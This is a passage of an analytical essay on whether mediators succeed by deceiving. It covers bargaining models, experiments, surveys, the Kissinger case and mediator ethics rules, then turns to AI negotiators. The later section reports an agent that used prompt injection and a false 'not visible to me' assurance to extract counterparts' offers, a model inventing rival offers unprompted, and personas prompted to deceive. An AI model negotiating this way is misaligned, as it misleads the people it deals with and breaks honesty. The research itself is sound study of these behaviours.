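Her record over many cases would be more informative. If 40% of rivals are resolved, an honest mediator will say "resolved" in about 42% of cases, and the chance of her saying it ten times in a row is about 1 in 6,000. Clients could limit her to saying it in 42% of cases. A mediator who wanted only peace would then save her warnings for the rivals most likely to fight, as an honest mediator would. But this works only if the cases are similar and clients can see what she told other people, which mediators usually keep confidential.

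Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that mediators from democracies are more credible because journalists there are more likely to uncover deception, and leaders who are caught face political consequences at home.

### Withholding information by a known rule

Confidentiality makes it harder to check a mediator's honesty, but it can help her prevent wars without lying. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies a mediator who knows only what the two sides tell her in private. Each side is strong or weak, and knows its own strength but not the other's. The mediator follows a rule that both sides know, and her proposals don't always reveal to one side what the other told her.

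Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, used a version with 100 points to divide. War destroys 30 of them. Two equally matched sides get 35 each from a war, while a strong side that fights a weak one takes all 70. When half of all sides are strong, the best rule is this:

| What the two sides report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
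| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70–30 in favour of the strong side five times in eight, and 50–50 otherwise |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 half the time, and otherwise quits, which leads to war |

Suppose a strong side reports its strength and receives a 50–50 proposal. If it knew that the other side was weak, it would fight for 70. But it can't be sure, because the mediator also makes this proposal to two strong sides. Under the rule, the chance that the other side is weak is 3/7, so fighting is worth

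(3/7 × 70) + (4/7 × 35) = 50

Since fighting is worth no more than the proposal, the strong side can accept it.

The mediator's threat to quit keeps weak sides honest. A weak side averages 43.75 points whether it tells the truth or pretends to be strong, because a pretender loses everything when it meets a strong side and the mediator quits. If she never quit, a weak side would average 56.25 points by pretending, and every weak side would do it. When both sides follow the rule, they avoid war seven times in eight.

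This mediator withholds information but doesn't lie. A lie works only if the listener believes something false, and the strong side's estimate of 3/7 is correct. One way to tell withholding from lying is to ask whether the method would still work if everyone knew about it. The rule works because both sides know it, whereas always saying "resolved" fails as soon as the country realises what the mediator is doing.

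Withholding information can still deceive people if they don't know the rule. For example, if the mediator had told the strong side that she always reveals a weak opponent, a 50–50 proposal would lead that side to believe its opponent was strong. That would be paltering, as in the land-sale experiment.

The strong side sometimes accepts 50 points when it could have won 70, but with mediation it still averages 52.5, the same as it would get by always fighting. The benefit goes to the weak side, which would average only 17.5 if the two always fought.

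According to Hörner and colleagues, a mediator who can only make proposals can prevent as many wars in this way as an arbitrator with the power to enforce them. For some combinations of strength and war costs, the mediator also prevents more wars than direct talks, where any admission of weakness goes straight to the opponent. This advantage depends on what the two sides are hiding. In a similar model by Fey and Ramsay, each side hides how costly it would find a war, not how likely it is to win, and mediation adds nothing to direct talks.

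The theory's biggest weakness is that it requires the mediator to keep her promise to quit. When both sides say they are strong, proposing 50–50 would prevent a war that quitting would cause, so a mediator who cares about peace will be tempted to break her own rule. Kydd objects to earlier models of this kind because they assume the mediator has no wishes of her own. Hörner and colleagues reply that real mediators and parties recognise the value of being able to quit, though they concede that without a commitment to quit, mediation may be no better than direct talks. A professional with a long-term reputation might keep the promise, but doing so might be much harder for someone mediating a single war that could kill thousands of people.

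### Laboratory tests

Casella and colleagues tested this rule with 144 people, mostly students, in 12 sessions at Columbia University. In each session, participants negotiated for 20 rounds by messaging each other directly and for 20 rounds through a computer that followed the best rule. The researchers displayed the rule on a screen. Participants also played rounds in which another participant acted as the mediator. In half of the sessions, half the players were strong, and in the other sessions, one third were. The theory predicted peace in 87.5% of computer-mediated negotiations when half the players were strong and 77.8% when one third were.

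Players were more honest with a mediator. The table shows how often weak players admitted that they were weak.

| Share of players who were strong | Direct messages | Human mediator | Computer mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 31% | 38% | 57% |
| One third | 30% | 49% | 64% |

But the extra honesty did not make peace more frequent, even with the computer. Part of the reason is that when half the players are strong, the rule works only if there is very little lying. If 57% of weak players admit their weakness and the rest claim to be strong, a strong player who receives a 50–50 proposal faces a weak opponent slightly more often than the rule was designed for. Fighting is then worth about 51 points instead of 50. A strong player who accepts anyway loses only about one point, but one who fights for that extra point causes a war in which the pair loses 30. Casella and colleagues also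 found many other strategies that only slightly reduced the earnings of the players who used them but led to a lot of conflict.

These results count against relying on a finely balanced rule, at least with inexperienced players. They show little about honest and dishonest mediators, because the computer couldn't lie and the human mediators could only propose a division or quit. The human mediators were also anonymous and worked with new people in each round, so they couldn't build a reputation. When a pair reached a peaceful deal, neither player learned how strong the opponent had been, so they couldn't check whether the proposal had been justified.

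A mediator who can punish the parties relies less on their believing what she tells them about each other. *Mediation and Conflict Prevention* (Eisenkopf and Bächtiger, 2013) describes an experiment on conflicts over a shared resource, in which a mediator who credibly threatened to punish uncooperative behaviour usually achieved the efficient outcome. *Mediation and Conflict Management* (Eisenkopf) reports similar results even when the mediator was biased towards one party or had nothing to gain from preventing the conflict. We would expect this if the parties were responding to the threat, since the punishment hurts just as much whichever party the mediator favours.

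Eisenkopf also found that communication with the mediator increased cooperation even when she could not punish anyone, so threats weren't the whole explanation. Kydd's theory doesn't easily explain this, but it doesn't rule it out. A mediator who suggests that both sides cooperate may help them coordinate without telling them anything new about each other. People may also dislike ignoring a reasonable request.

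None of these experiments compares truthful mediators with deceptive ones over a series of cases. Such a study may exist, but the experimental literature is small. Casella and colleagues knew of only one other experiment that tested a theoretical mediation mechanism. *When Does Mediation Work?*, by Brunetti, Ferreira and Tarroux, still describes the causal evidence on when and why mediation succeeds as limited. The closest evidence comes from the bargaining and trust games described earlier, in which people punished partners who had lied to them. Those partners lied to take money for themselves, and people might be more forgiving of a mediator who lied to prevent a fight.

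Researchers could test this using the example of the disputed territory. They could give mediators evidence that is right 90% of the time, pay them only for preventing wars, and have each one advise a series of countries that can see the mediator's past reports. In half of the groups, everyone would learn after each case whether the rival would have fought. If reputation keeps mediators honest, those in this half should say "weak" more often when their evidence points that way, and the countries should be more willing to follow their advice. In the other half, a mediator could give false warnings in a modest share of cases and no one could tell.

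## How mediators succeed in practice

Real mediators have reputations to protect, unlike the anonymous mediators in laboratory experiments, so their records might show whether deception helps. Several studies conclude that "manipulative" mediation works, but in these studies the word means directive rather than deceptive.

In *International Mediation*, Zartman and Touval (1985) draw mainly on eight case studies to distinguish three roles for mediators. A communicator carries messages between parties who can't contact each other directly without looking weak. A formulator also comes up with terms that the parties can't think of themselves because they are too committed to their positions. A manipulator uses power to push the parties towards an agreement.

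They trace this power, or leverage, to three sources. The parties may need a way out that only the mediator can provide. The mediator may be able to strengthen or weaken one side, for instance with arms or votes at the United Nations. The mediator may also have rewards to offer or withhold. Henry Kissinger, as American Secretary of State, offered economic aid to the white settlers of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. The Organization of American States told Latin American governments in conflict that they would get no development funds until they reached an agreement.

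Mediators can do all of this without lying. An offer of aid works only if the other side believes it, so a reputation for lying would weaken a directive mediator. Zartman and Touval also want a mediator acting as a communicator to convey messages accurately, however tactfully they are worded.

Still, they expect a powerful mediator to manage appearances. They acknowledge that rewards buy consent, but say that rewards should not look like an attempt to do so. A mediator may also have to favour one side without seeming to, and may support the weaker side to prolong a stalemate, because parties who can't win are more willing to accept help. If the parties don't realise why the stalemate is continuing, this comes close to deception, and a researcher who counts rewards and threats would not notice it.

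### Quick agreements and lasting peace

*Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues, 2006) is the main comparison of the three styles. It uses the International Crisis Behavior project's records of international crises between 1918 and 2001. A crisis in this sense begins when hostile words or acts between states change or intensify, which makes fighting more likely and unsettles the wider international system (Inman, Kishi and colleagues, 2014, *Cultural Influences on Mediation in International Crises*).

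Manipulation had the strongest effect on whether the parties signed a formal agreement and on whether mediation helped end the crisis. Facilitation, in which the mediator mainly helps the parties communicate, did the most to reduce tension over the long run. Beardsley and colleagues therefore advise mediators to use a balance of styles.

Experiments also favour a forceful style in the short run. *Mediating International Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues, 2003) combined historical records with simulated crises in which people negotiated on behalf of states. Mediation made agreement more likely, shortened the simulated crises and left participants more satisfied. A manipulative style was more likely than a facilitative one to bring a crisis under control. Wilkenfeld and colleagues' later book defines manipulation as the use of sanctions or rewards, so this is also evidence about leverage.

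A Swedish review of mediation research, EBA (2017), describes a similar pattern. Coercive mediation tends to produce faster agreements and reduce violence sooner, but some studies suggest that the resulting peace is of lower quality or doesn't last as long. Less coercive mediation seems to produce more durable agreements and more satisfied parties.

One explanation, from Beardsley's *Agreement without Peace* (2008), is that mediation helps the parties find terms they can both accept but can also create artificial incentives to sign. When the mediator's influence fades and the parties' demands change, the agreement may prove less durable than one they would have reached by themselves.

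Suppose a government expects to get 50 points by continuing a conflict, and the terms on offer are worth only 42. A mediator adds aid worth 15 points, so the government signs a deal worth 57. Five years later, the mediator has lost interest and the aid is worth only 5. The deal is now worth 47, and the government has a reason to break it. Without a mediator, the government would have held out for terms worth at least 50, which might have taken longer to find but would not have depended on continued outside aid.

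Deception could cause the same problem. If the mediator had won the government's agreement by exaggerating the enemy's strength, the deal would lose its appeal once the government learned the truth. But Beardsley's evidence is about mediation in general and doesn't separate the effects of lies from those of aid.

Another weakness of the comparison of styles is that mediators aren't assigned to crises at random. Suppose that lasting peace follows 60% of easy crises and 20% of hard ones, whatever style the mediator uses. If four in five manipulative mediations take place in hard crises, but only one in five facilitative ones do, lasting peace will follow 28% of manipulative mediations and 52% of facilitative ones, and manipulation will appear to harm the peace even though style makes no difference.

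Statistical controls can reduce this problem, but only for features of a crisis that researchers can measure. If powerful mediators get the harder cases, their success at securing agreements is more impressive than it looks, and their weaker record on lasting peace counts less against them. But they might instead choose crises that are ready to end, in which case their success at securing agreements would be partly due to timing.

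### Favouring one side without misleading the other

A mediator can also be biased without being dishonest. Zartman (2008), in *Bias, Prenegotiation and Leverage in Mediation*, argues that ties to one side can be an advantage if the mediator can get that side to agree. He still expects the mediator to carry messages honestly and to look for terms that satisfy both parties. During the Iran hostage crisis, for example, the United States accepted Algeria as a mediator without needing to think it was neutral, because Algeria had access to people close to Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini.

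Biased mediators may also secure different terms. In *Who Brings Which Peace*, Svensson examined 124 peace agreements from civil wars between 1989 and 2004 and found that deals reached with biased mediators were more likely to include power sharing, security guarantees from outsiders, and provisions for justice. He argues that biased mediators want to protect their own side and have the influence to make it accept costly concessions. However, these provisions may not be carried out, and biased and neutral mediators may enter different kinds of wars.

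Mediators with opposing biases can balance one another. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* found that mediation attempts between 1989 and 2005 were more likely to produce an agreement when the mediators included friends of both the government and the rebels. Each side might then have a mediator it trusts to tell it whether the other side's promises are credible. The finding fits the theory that a mediator's sympathies can make her more believable, but it doesn't show that the mediators told the truth.

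### What mediators and lawyers credit for success

Mediators in business and employment disputes usually have no aid or weapons to offer, so their success should depend more on personal skill. *Further investigation into the secrets of successful and unsuccessful mediators* (Goldberg and Shaw, 2008) reports three surveys of those skills.

In the first study, Goldberg asked 30 experienced mediators what enabled them to get settlements. Nearly all had mediated more than 100 disputes. Three-quarters said their ability to build rapport, meaning a relationship of understanding, empathy and trust, was central. Most of them said they built rapport by listening in a way that showed they cared about the parties, while others credited their honesty and ethics.

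For the second survey, each mediator supplied the names of people who had represented the parties in six of their mediations. Of the 329 people contacted, 216 replied, and 70% of those were lawyers. The respondents described in their own words why the mediator was successful. The table shows some of the reasons they gave.

| Reason for success | Average share citing it |
|---|---|
| Friendly, empathic, likable | 60% |
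| Honest, neutral, trustworthy | 53% |
| Smart, well prepared, knows the law or contract | 47% |
| Patient and persistent | 35% |
| Realistic about the likely result in court | 33% |
| Asks good questions and listens | 28% |
| Diplomatic, makes both sides feel they are winning | 21% |
| Proposes creative solutions | 18% |
| Persuasive | 2% |

Few of the mediators had mentioned their ability to predict what a court would do, but a third of their clients valued it. Hardly anyone called a mediator persuasive, perhaps because people don't notice the best persuasion when it's used on them.

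Goldberg and Shaw stress that 11 of the 13 mediators with the highest overall scores stood out for friendliness, integrity or preparation. But these were three of the five categories that made up the overall score, so doing well on them automatically raised a mediator's score.

Clients who praised a mediator's friendliness were not significantly more likely to praise her honesty. Of the categories, only being well prepared and giving useful predictions about court were clearly correlated. The analysis included just 26 mediators, so a correlation had to reach about 0.39 to be significant, and a moderate one could easily have been missed. Someone who writes about a mediator's warmth may also not bother to mention her honesty. Even so, the survey doesn't support the idea that likable mediators are especially honest.

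The third survey asked the same 216 people whether a mediator had ever behaved so badly that a settlement became less likely, or that they would never use that mediator again. Lack of integrity was the most common complaint, at 48%. Examples included leaking a confidence, misreporting the other side's position, and caring only about the settlement the mediator preferred. The next most common complaints were that the mediator carried messages without pushing either side (24%), lacked empathy (20%), or didn't understand the case (17%).

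These complaints suggest that clients distinguish pressure from dishonesty. They want a mediator to challenge unreasonable positions but object when she misleads them. The figures don't mean that half of all mediators are dishonest, since a lawyer may remember one bad case out of fifty.

### Why the surveys can't detect successful deception

A mediator who misleads clients has a reason not to list that among her strengths. Clients' ratings of mediators have the same flaw as lawyers' ratings of their opponents, because both clients and lawyers may rate someone as honest when they haven't detected the deception.

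Suppose a mediator misleads someone in half of her cases, and one lie in twenty is discovered. Six of her cases would contain about three lies, and the chance that all three remain undiscovered is about 86% (0.95³). She could also have left out any case that went wrong, since the mediators in the second survey supplied the names themselves. The complaints in the third survey likewise include only deceptions that someone discovered.

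A mediator can use rapport to learn what the parties need or to find out how to exploit them, so rapport doesn't show whether a mediator is manipulative either. One admiring client wrote that a mediator "knows what buttons to push, when to push them, and how hard". That could describe someone who understands people well and helps them think clearly, or someone who plays on their fears.

Mediators can also learn to create some of the appearance of rapport. According to the law professors' blog post *Call Mediation Profs*, Goldberg and Shaw concluded that trainers can't teach empathy but can teach ways of showing genuine concern. This training would help a mediator who feels no concern as well as one who is honest but awkward.

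### Kissinger between Israel and its neighbours

Historical archives can reveal deceptions that the people involved never noticed, and Kissinger's "shuttle diplomacy" after the October 1973 war is among the best-documented cases. He flew between Israel and its Arab opponents, carrying proposals. ADST's *On the Road Again* (2016), an account from an American project that records diplomats' memories, reports three agreements. Israel and Egypt agreed to separate their armies in January 1974, after eight days of shuttling, and Israel and Syria did so in May, after a month. Israel and Egypt signed a second agreement in September 1975.

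Kissinger was a biased mediator. The Intercept's *Syrian Archives Add New Details to Henry Kissinger's Disastrous Record* (2017) describes his aims as protecting Israel and keeping the Soviet Union out of the negotiations. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, knew that Kissinger favoured Israel and, in Zartman's account, counted on this bias to improve Egypt's position.

There is good evidence that Kissinger told different people different things before the shuttles began. On 22 October 1973, just after negotiating a ceasefire in Moscow, he met Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir. Declassified American minutes record him telling her that Washington would not protest violently if something happened overnight while he was flying home. The Israelis could take this as permission to keep advancing, which the Soviets and Egyptians had not agreed to.

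A few days later, American forces went on alert around the world, supposedly to deter the Soviet Union from intervening. Catalyst (2023), a left-wing journal, reports that Kissinger told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the alert was "mostly determined by domestic considerations", while telling others the opposite. It cites Raymond Garthoff, a specialist on the Soviet Union, who concluded that the Soviets had not been seeking a war and that the alert was mainly meant to gain diplomatic leverage.

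Historians and diplomats disagree about how far Kissinger behaved this way during his shuttle diplomacy and what it achieved. One early academic assessment accused him of deliberate ambiguity, deception and outright lies, and judged these unsuitable for diplomacy. Martin Indyk, a former American diplomat who wrote a history of the negotiations, puts more weight on American power. In a King's College London review of Indyk's book, the reviewer describes Kissinger using his forceful personality to get the most out of American military and economic strength, and admires his ability to keep the talks moving, or at least give "an illusion of motion" when there was little progress.

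That illusion was a mild deception, and it may have been useful, because parties who think talks have failed may start fighting again. But Kissinger's critics are less impressed by the whole effort. *He'll Have Ye Smilin'*, a review of Indyk's book in the London Review of Books by a writer who was living in Beirut during the war, refers to Kissinger's "use and abuse of power".

Indyk himself blames Kissinger for two large failures, according to a review published by INSS (2023), an Israeli research institute. Kissinger might have prevented the war if he had taken Sadat seriously from the start, and the Palestinian conflict might have gone very differently if he had helped King Hussein of Jordan regain a foothold in the West Bank. In both cases Kissinger misjudged what other people wanted, and being a better liar would not have prevented either failure.

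American leverage could explain much of his success without any deception. After talks on a second agreement with Egypt collapsed in March 1975, the United States announced a "reassessment" of its Middle East policy, delayed deliveries of military equipment to Israel and put off considering Israeli requests for aid. Zartman and Touval call this a rare example of effective leverage. Israel signed the agreement about six months after the collapse. Large amounts of economic aid to Egypt and Israel also helped support the agreements.

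This leverage may also have protected Kissinger from the usual penalty for lying. In the earlier model of repeated negotiation, a liar can lose only what the victim can take away by leaving. A company that catches its mediator lying can hire another, but Egypt and Israel couldn't get what the United States could offer from anyone else. They dealt with Kissinger repeatedly over 20 months, which might mean that he told them few serious lies, or that he did lie and they had too much to lose by walking away.

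The durability of the agreements doesn't settle the question either. In *The Mediation Dilemma*, Beardsley argues that mediation often leaves a fragile peace, and Kissinger's diplomacy is one of his cases. Yet Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979 and have not fought a war since. The peace may have lasted because the terms suited both countries, or because the United States kept paying for it, so the incentives didn't fade as Beardsley would expect. Neither explanation gives much reason to think that deception made the peace last.

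### Private meetings and the rules on honesty

Kissinger could give each side a different account because he met them separately. Mediators in civil disputes also often meet each side privately, in sessions called caucuses. According to seminar materials from the U.S. Courts (2018), caucuses make settlement more likely and leave participants more satisfied.

Mediators have good reason to keep some of what the parties say in these meetings secret. Suppose a seller would accept $40,000 for a boat and a buyer would pay $60,000. Neither wants to tell the other this, because a buyer who knew the seller's limit would offer $41,000. Both can safely tell a mediator, who can then propose $50,000 without revealing either limit. She withholds information from both, but neither has to believe anything false for the proposal to work. If she instead tells the seller that the buyer will never pay more than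 $45,000, she is lying, and the lie may cost the seller $5,000.

Mediators face a subtler temptation when they discuss the strength of a case. Suppose a claimant is suing for $100,000, a trial would cost each side $10,000, and the claimant's true chance of winning is 50%. Both sides are overconfident. The claimant puts the chance at 70% and won't settle for less than $60,000, while the defendant puts it at 30% and won't pay more than $40,000. Suppose each side moves its estimate halfway towards whatever figure the mediator gives it in private.

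| What the mediator tells them | Claimant's new estimate | Least the claimant accepts | Defendant's new estimate | Most the defendant pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | $60,000 | 30% | $40,000 |
| 50% to both | 60% | $50,000 | 40% | $50,000 |
| 30% to the claimant, 70% to the defendant | 50% | $40,000 | 50% | $60,000 |

If the mediator is honest, the parties can settle only at exactly $50,000. If she exaggerates to each of them, both end up with the correct estimate and can settle anywhere from $40,000 to $60,000. This is probably the best argument for letting a mediator lie, since the lie cancels out the parties' own biases and saves them the cost of a trial.

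But the argument depends on her knowing how much weight the parties will give her advice. If they believed her completely, the claimant would accept as little as $20,000 and the defendant would pay as much as $80,000, so the worse haggler could lose a lot of money. And if lawyers learn that mediators exaggerate, they will discount honest warnings as well. One respondent in Goldberg and Shaw's third survey complained that some mediators lost all credibility by telling both sides that their case "stinks".

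A mediator could have a similar effect without lying. She could truthfully discuss only the weaknesses of each side's case, which would be a kind of paltering if she let them think the assessment was balanced. If she told both sides at the start that she would concentrate on weaknesses, the same conversation would be honest and might still make them less overconfident.

Professional rules allow mediators to keep secrets but not to lie about important facts. The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, which three American professional bodies adopted in 2005, forbid mediators from passing on what someone says in a private meeting without that person's consent and from knowingly misrepresenting any material fact or circumstance.

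The word "material" is open to interpretation. The American Bar Association's rules for lawyers also forbid false statements of material fact, but under its commentary, statements about what settlement a party would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. A lawyer may therefore be able to bluff about a client's limit. It is less clear whether a mediator may repeat a bluff she knows is false, because the parties rely on a mediator, unlike a lawyer, not to take sides.

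The rules don't establish how mediators behave, either. In *Mediation's Dirty Little Secret* (2000), the law professor James Coben claimed that mediators routinely deceive the parties. The article was on the reading list for *Mediation Manipulation*, an ethics colloquium that the federal court for the Eastern District of New York held with Columbia Law School. How common the practice is is hard to check, because when a mediator lies to one side about the other's position, the people best able to recognise the lie are usually in another room. One of Goldberg and Shaw's respondents learned that a mediator had misreported an offer only by talking to the opposing lawyer later. Lawyers who meet often can compare accounts in this way, but hostile governments may never do so.

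## What the human evidence implies for AI negotiators

Researchers can test whether an AI negotiator does as well without misleading anyone, because they can run the same negotiation a thousand times, change one instruction and read every message. Nobody can rerun Kissinger's shuttle diplomacy to find out the same about him. Most AI negotiators are large language models, programs that companies train on huge amounts of text until they can hold a conversation. The user gives the model a prompt, a written instruction that might state a seller's lowest price and tell the model to be friendly.

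Companies already use AI negotiators. Walmart uses agents from a firm called Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 did as well as or better than business students who had taken a semester of classes, on cases from an MBA negotiation course. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people and several language models played bargaining games under identical conditions. The two groups made similar total gains, though the models traded more cautiously.

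### A tournament of prompts

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so they differed only in their instructions. Each agent negotiated with every other agent over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Only the rental and the job allowed trades between issues. The paper's analysis covered about 120,000 negotiations, and *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* (Walsh) gives a total of more than 180,000 for the published version.

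The team scored each prompt for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness). Warm agents reached more deals and left their counterparts more satisfied. They also earned more points in the rental and job negotiations. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less than cold ones, and dominant agents claimed more.

Both results can be true, as a hypothetical example shows. If a warm agent reaches a deal in 80% of negotiations and earns 50 points per deal, it averages 40 points per negotiation. A cold agent that reaches a deal in 55% and earns 60 points per deal averages 33. The cold agent gets better terms but averages less because it drives too many counterparts away.

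This resembles the human results, in which people high in psychopathy took a larger share of a smaller deal. But the participants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who asked for warmth may also have written better prompts in other ways. Jared Curhan, a member of the team, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has such poor alternatives that it will put up with rudeness.

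One of the agents that claimed the most value did so by deceiving its counterparts. Its designer named it Inject+Voss, after a negotiation author and prompt injection, a technique that puts instructions in a message so that the model reading it obeys them. The agent asked its counterparts what they might offer and, according to MIT Sloan, assured them that this would "not be visible to me, so be as honest as possible". It then used what they revealed to push for better terms. A human counterpart would probably not have taken the request seriously.

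Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction, and it lost the competition because the rankings counted satisfaction as well as points. The overall winner used a more traditional method. It was prompted to work out both sides' priorities, its own walk-away price and possible concessions before making offers, and to keep this analysis to itself. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for value created, the 93rd for value claimed and the 97th for counterpart satisfaction. Keeping its analysis private was ordinary confidentiality, so the best negotiator in this competition was not the best manipulator.

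But that result depends on the scoring. If the organisers had awarded the prize for value claimed alone, deception would have looked like a very good strategy. Every negotiation in the competition was also a one-off, so Inject+Voss never faced a counterpart that remembered it.

### Assigned personalities

A model can at least act Machiavellian in one negotiation and altruistic in the next, whereas a person can't change personality between negotiations. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) gave six models different personas and had them haggle over a product that cost the seller 40 units of an invented currency and was worth 60 to the buyer. The seller won if the price was above 50, and the buyer won if it was below. The table shows how often each persona won across 1,737 rounds.

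| Persona | Wins as seller | Wins as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 65% | 63% |
| Cunning | 64% | 62% |
| Selfish | 51% | 55% |
| Desperate | 44% | 61% |
| None assigned | 33% | 48% |
| Cooperative | 16% | 42% |
| Altruistic | 15% | 44% |

The prompts told cunning agents to use deception and desperate agents to exaggerate their hardship. Both did better than agents with no persona, so manipulative instructions seem to help when the parties are bargaining only over price. But competitive agents, whose prompts told them to push hard, did about as well as cunning ones. Across both roles, competitive agents won 64.3% of rounds and cunning agents won 62.8%. If the rounds are independent, the 95% interval for the cunning agents' advantage runs from about −7.5 to +4.5 percentage points, so deception added little, if anything, to toughness. Bargaining only over price is also the setting most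 favourable to toughness, because there is no value to create and no relationship to protect.

Acting out a personality is different from having one. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) compared 248 disputes between people with 1,000 simulated disputes between models. In each, a buyer and a seller argued over a sports jersey bought for a sick nephew and had to settle issues such as a refund, bad reviews and an apology. The researchers had measured the people's Big Five traits, and they used adjectives in the prompt to give the models matching profiles.

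None of the traits significantly predicted how well the people did. Among the simulated negotiators, higher agreeableness predicted lower scores for all three models tested, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Other traits mattered for only some of the models.

Part of this contrast may come from how the studies were designed. The researchers also made agreeable agents care more about the apology, which changed what their agreements were worth, so some of the link between agreeableness and score may not come from how they bargained. The human study could reliably detect only correlations above about 0.13, even if the 496 people's scores were independent. Still, it makes sense that instructions have stronger effects than traits, because an agreeable person may put friendliness aside when money is involved, while a model told to be "very" agreeable has been told how to behave in this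 negotiation.

These studies therefore can't confirm or refute the findings about people high in Machiavellianism. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) proposes using assigned personas to test theories about people, and lists as an open question whether Machiavellianism is more than high dominance with low warmth. It also cautions that an agent's warm or dominant behaviour may not reflect a stable disposition of the kind people have.

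### Lies that nobody asked for

Cunning agents lie because they are instructed to. It is more worrying if a model lies when given only a goal. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who had done the same exercise.

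The model o4-mini invented an outside offer, such as another interested buyer, in 7% of negotiations, compared with 5% for GPT-4.1-nano and 3% for people. These differences are too small to conclude that the models lie more often than people do. With 100 negotiations, a rate of 7% has a 95% interval from about 3% to 14%. Invented offers became more common when the prompt left out details about the house and its neighbourhood, perhaps because a model with no real arguments is more likely to make one up.

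When acting as sellers, three of the same four models tended to reveal their lowest acceptable price early, despite instructions not to. A negotiator that invents a rival buyer but also gives away its own limit is willing to deceive but not very good at it. In the experiments on lying, people's manipulative attitudes didn't reliably come with skill either.

### Capability and the size of the deal

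Shah and colleagues also concluded that better models don't negotiate better. Liang and Xu concluded nearly the opposite after running 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In their exercise, a buyer and a seller agreed on a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knew how much demand to expect.

Before counting the cost of delay, the most capable models achieved 98.9% of the greatest possible joint gain and the weakest achieved 91.0%. The weakest also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the most capable never did. Capability accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in efficiency that the experiment's design produced.

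The disagreement probably comes from the tasks. The house sale had a fixed $10,000 to divide, so there was no extra value for a better model to find. Each model also bargained against itself, so it lost as a buyer whatever it gained as a seller. That design can reveal clumsy tactics, but it can't show whether one model would beat another. All four models were also small, which left little difference in capability to measure.

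In Liang and Xu's experiment, the division of the gains depended most on how patient each side was prompted to be, and less on capability. It also varied by company. When models from the same company negotiated with each other, buyers took an average of 70% of the gains with Alibaba's Qwen models, 50% with Google's and 40% with OpenAI's. Within OpenAI's family, the more capable model got somewhat more. But Alibaba's most capable model was the weakest seller against other companies' models, keeping only 27%.

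This is fairly close to the human pattern, in which cognitive ability also raised the joint value of a deal more than it raised a negotiator's own share. So a client who wants an AI mediator to find overlooked trades has good reason to choose a highly capable model, but can infer little from that capability about how the model will treat each side.

### Persuasion is not manipulation

The strongest evidence on AI influence comes from studies of persuasion rather than negotiation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy before and after a text chat with a person or an AI system that argued for it. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

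Compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Across four experiments and 18,978 conversations, the AI systems were more persuasive than every group of people they faced. In the last experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift by about 21p compared with an unrelated chat, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7p. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was too small to detect.

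Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through any form of communication. Manipulation, as defined at the start, requires deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. If a fundraiser accurately tells a donor what £1 buys and she decides to give it, the fundraiser has persuaded her without manipulating her. A large shift in opinion is therefore not evidence of manipulation until someone checks how the persuader produced it.

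In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the AI systems seem to have won by making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited the systems to human message lengths and typing speeds, the systems made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

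An AI system that persuades honestly could therefore probably persuade dishonestly without learning anything new. It would only have to drop the requirement that its claims be true. Even accurate claims could become manipulative if they arrive faster than a reader can examine them, since that exploits limited attention. But some of the systems were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, which suggests that persuasive ability doesn't determine how honestly a model uses it.

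The listeners also had nothing to lose by being convinced. A negotiator who is told that her factory is worth half what she thought has a reason to check the claim. The researchers acknowledge that experienced negotiators might do better against AI than the people they tested.

### Practice, guilt and nerves

Several features of human life may keep negotiation skill and manipulation skill apart, so it is worth asking whether AI systems share them.

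People have limited time to practise. Someone with a strong conscience may spend twenty years making honest deals and rarely lie about anything important, so she would probably lie badly if she tried. A model trained on text doesn't have this limit, because it can learn from accounts of both honest mediators and swindlers. In the persona study, the same models played cooperative and cunning sellers, with no sign that being good at one role made them bad at the other.

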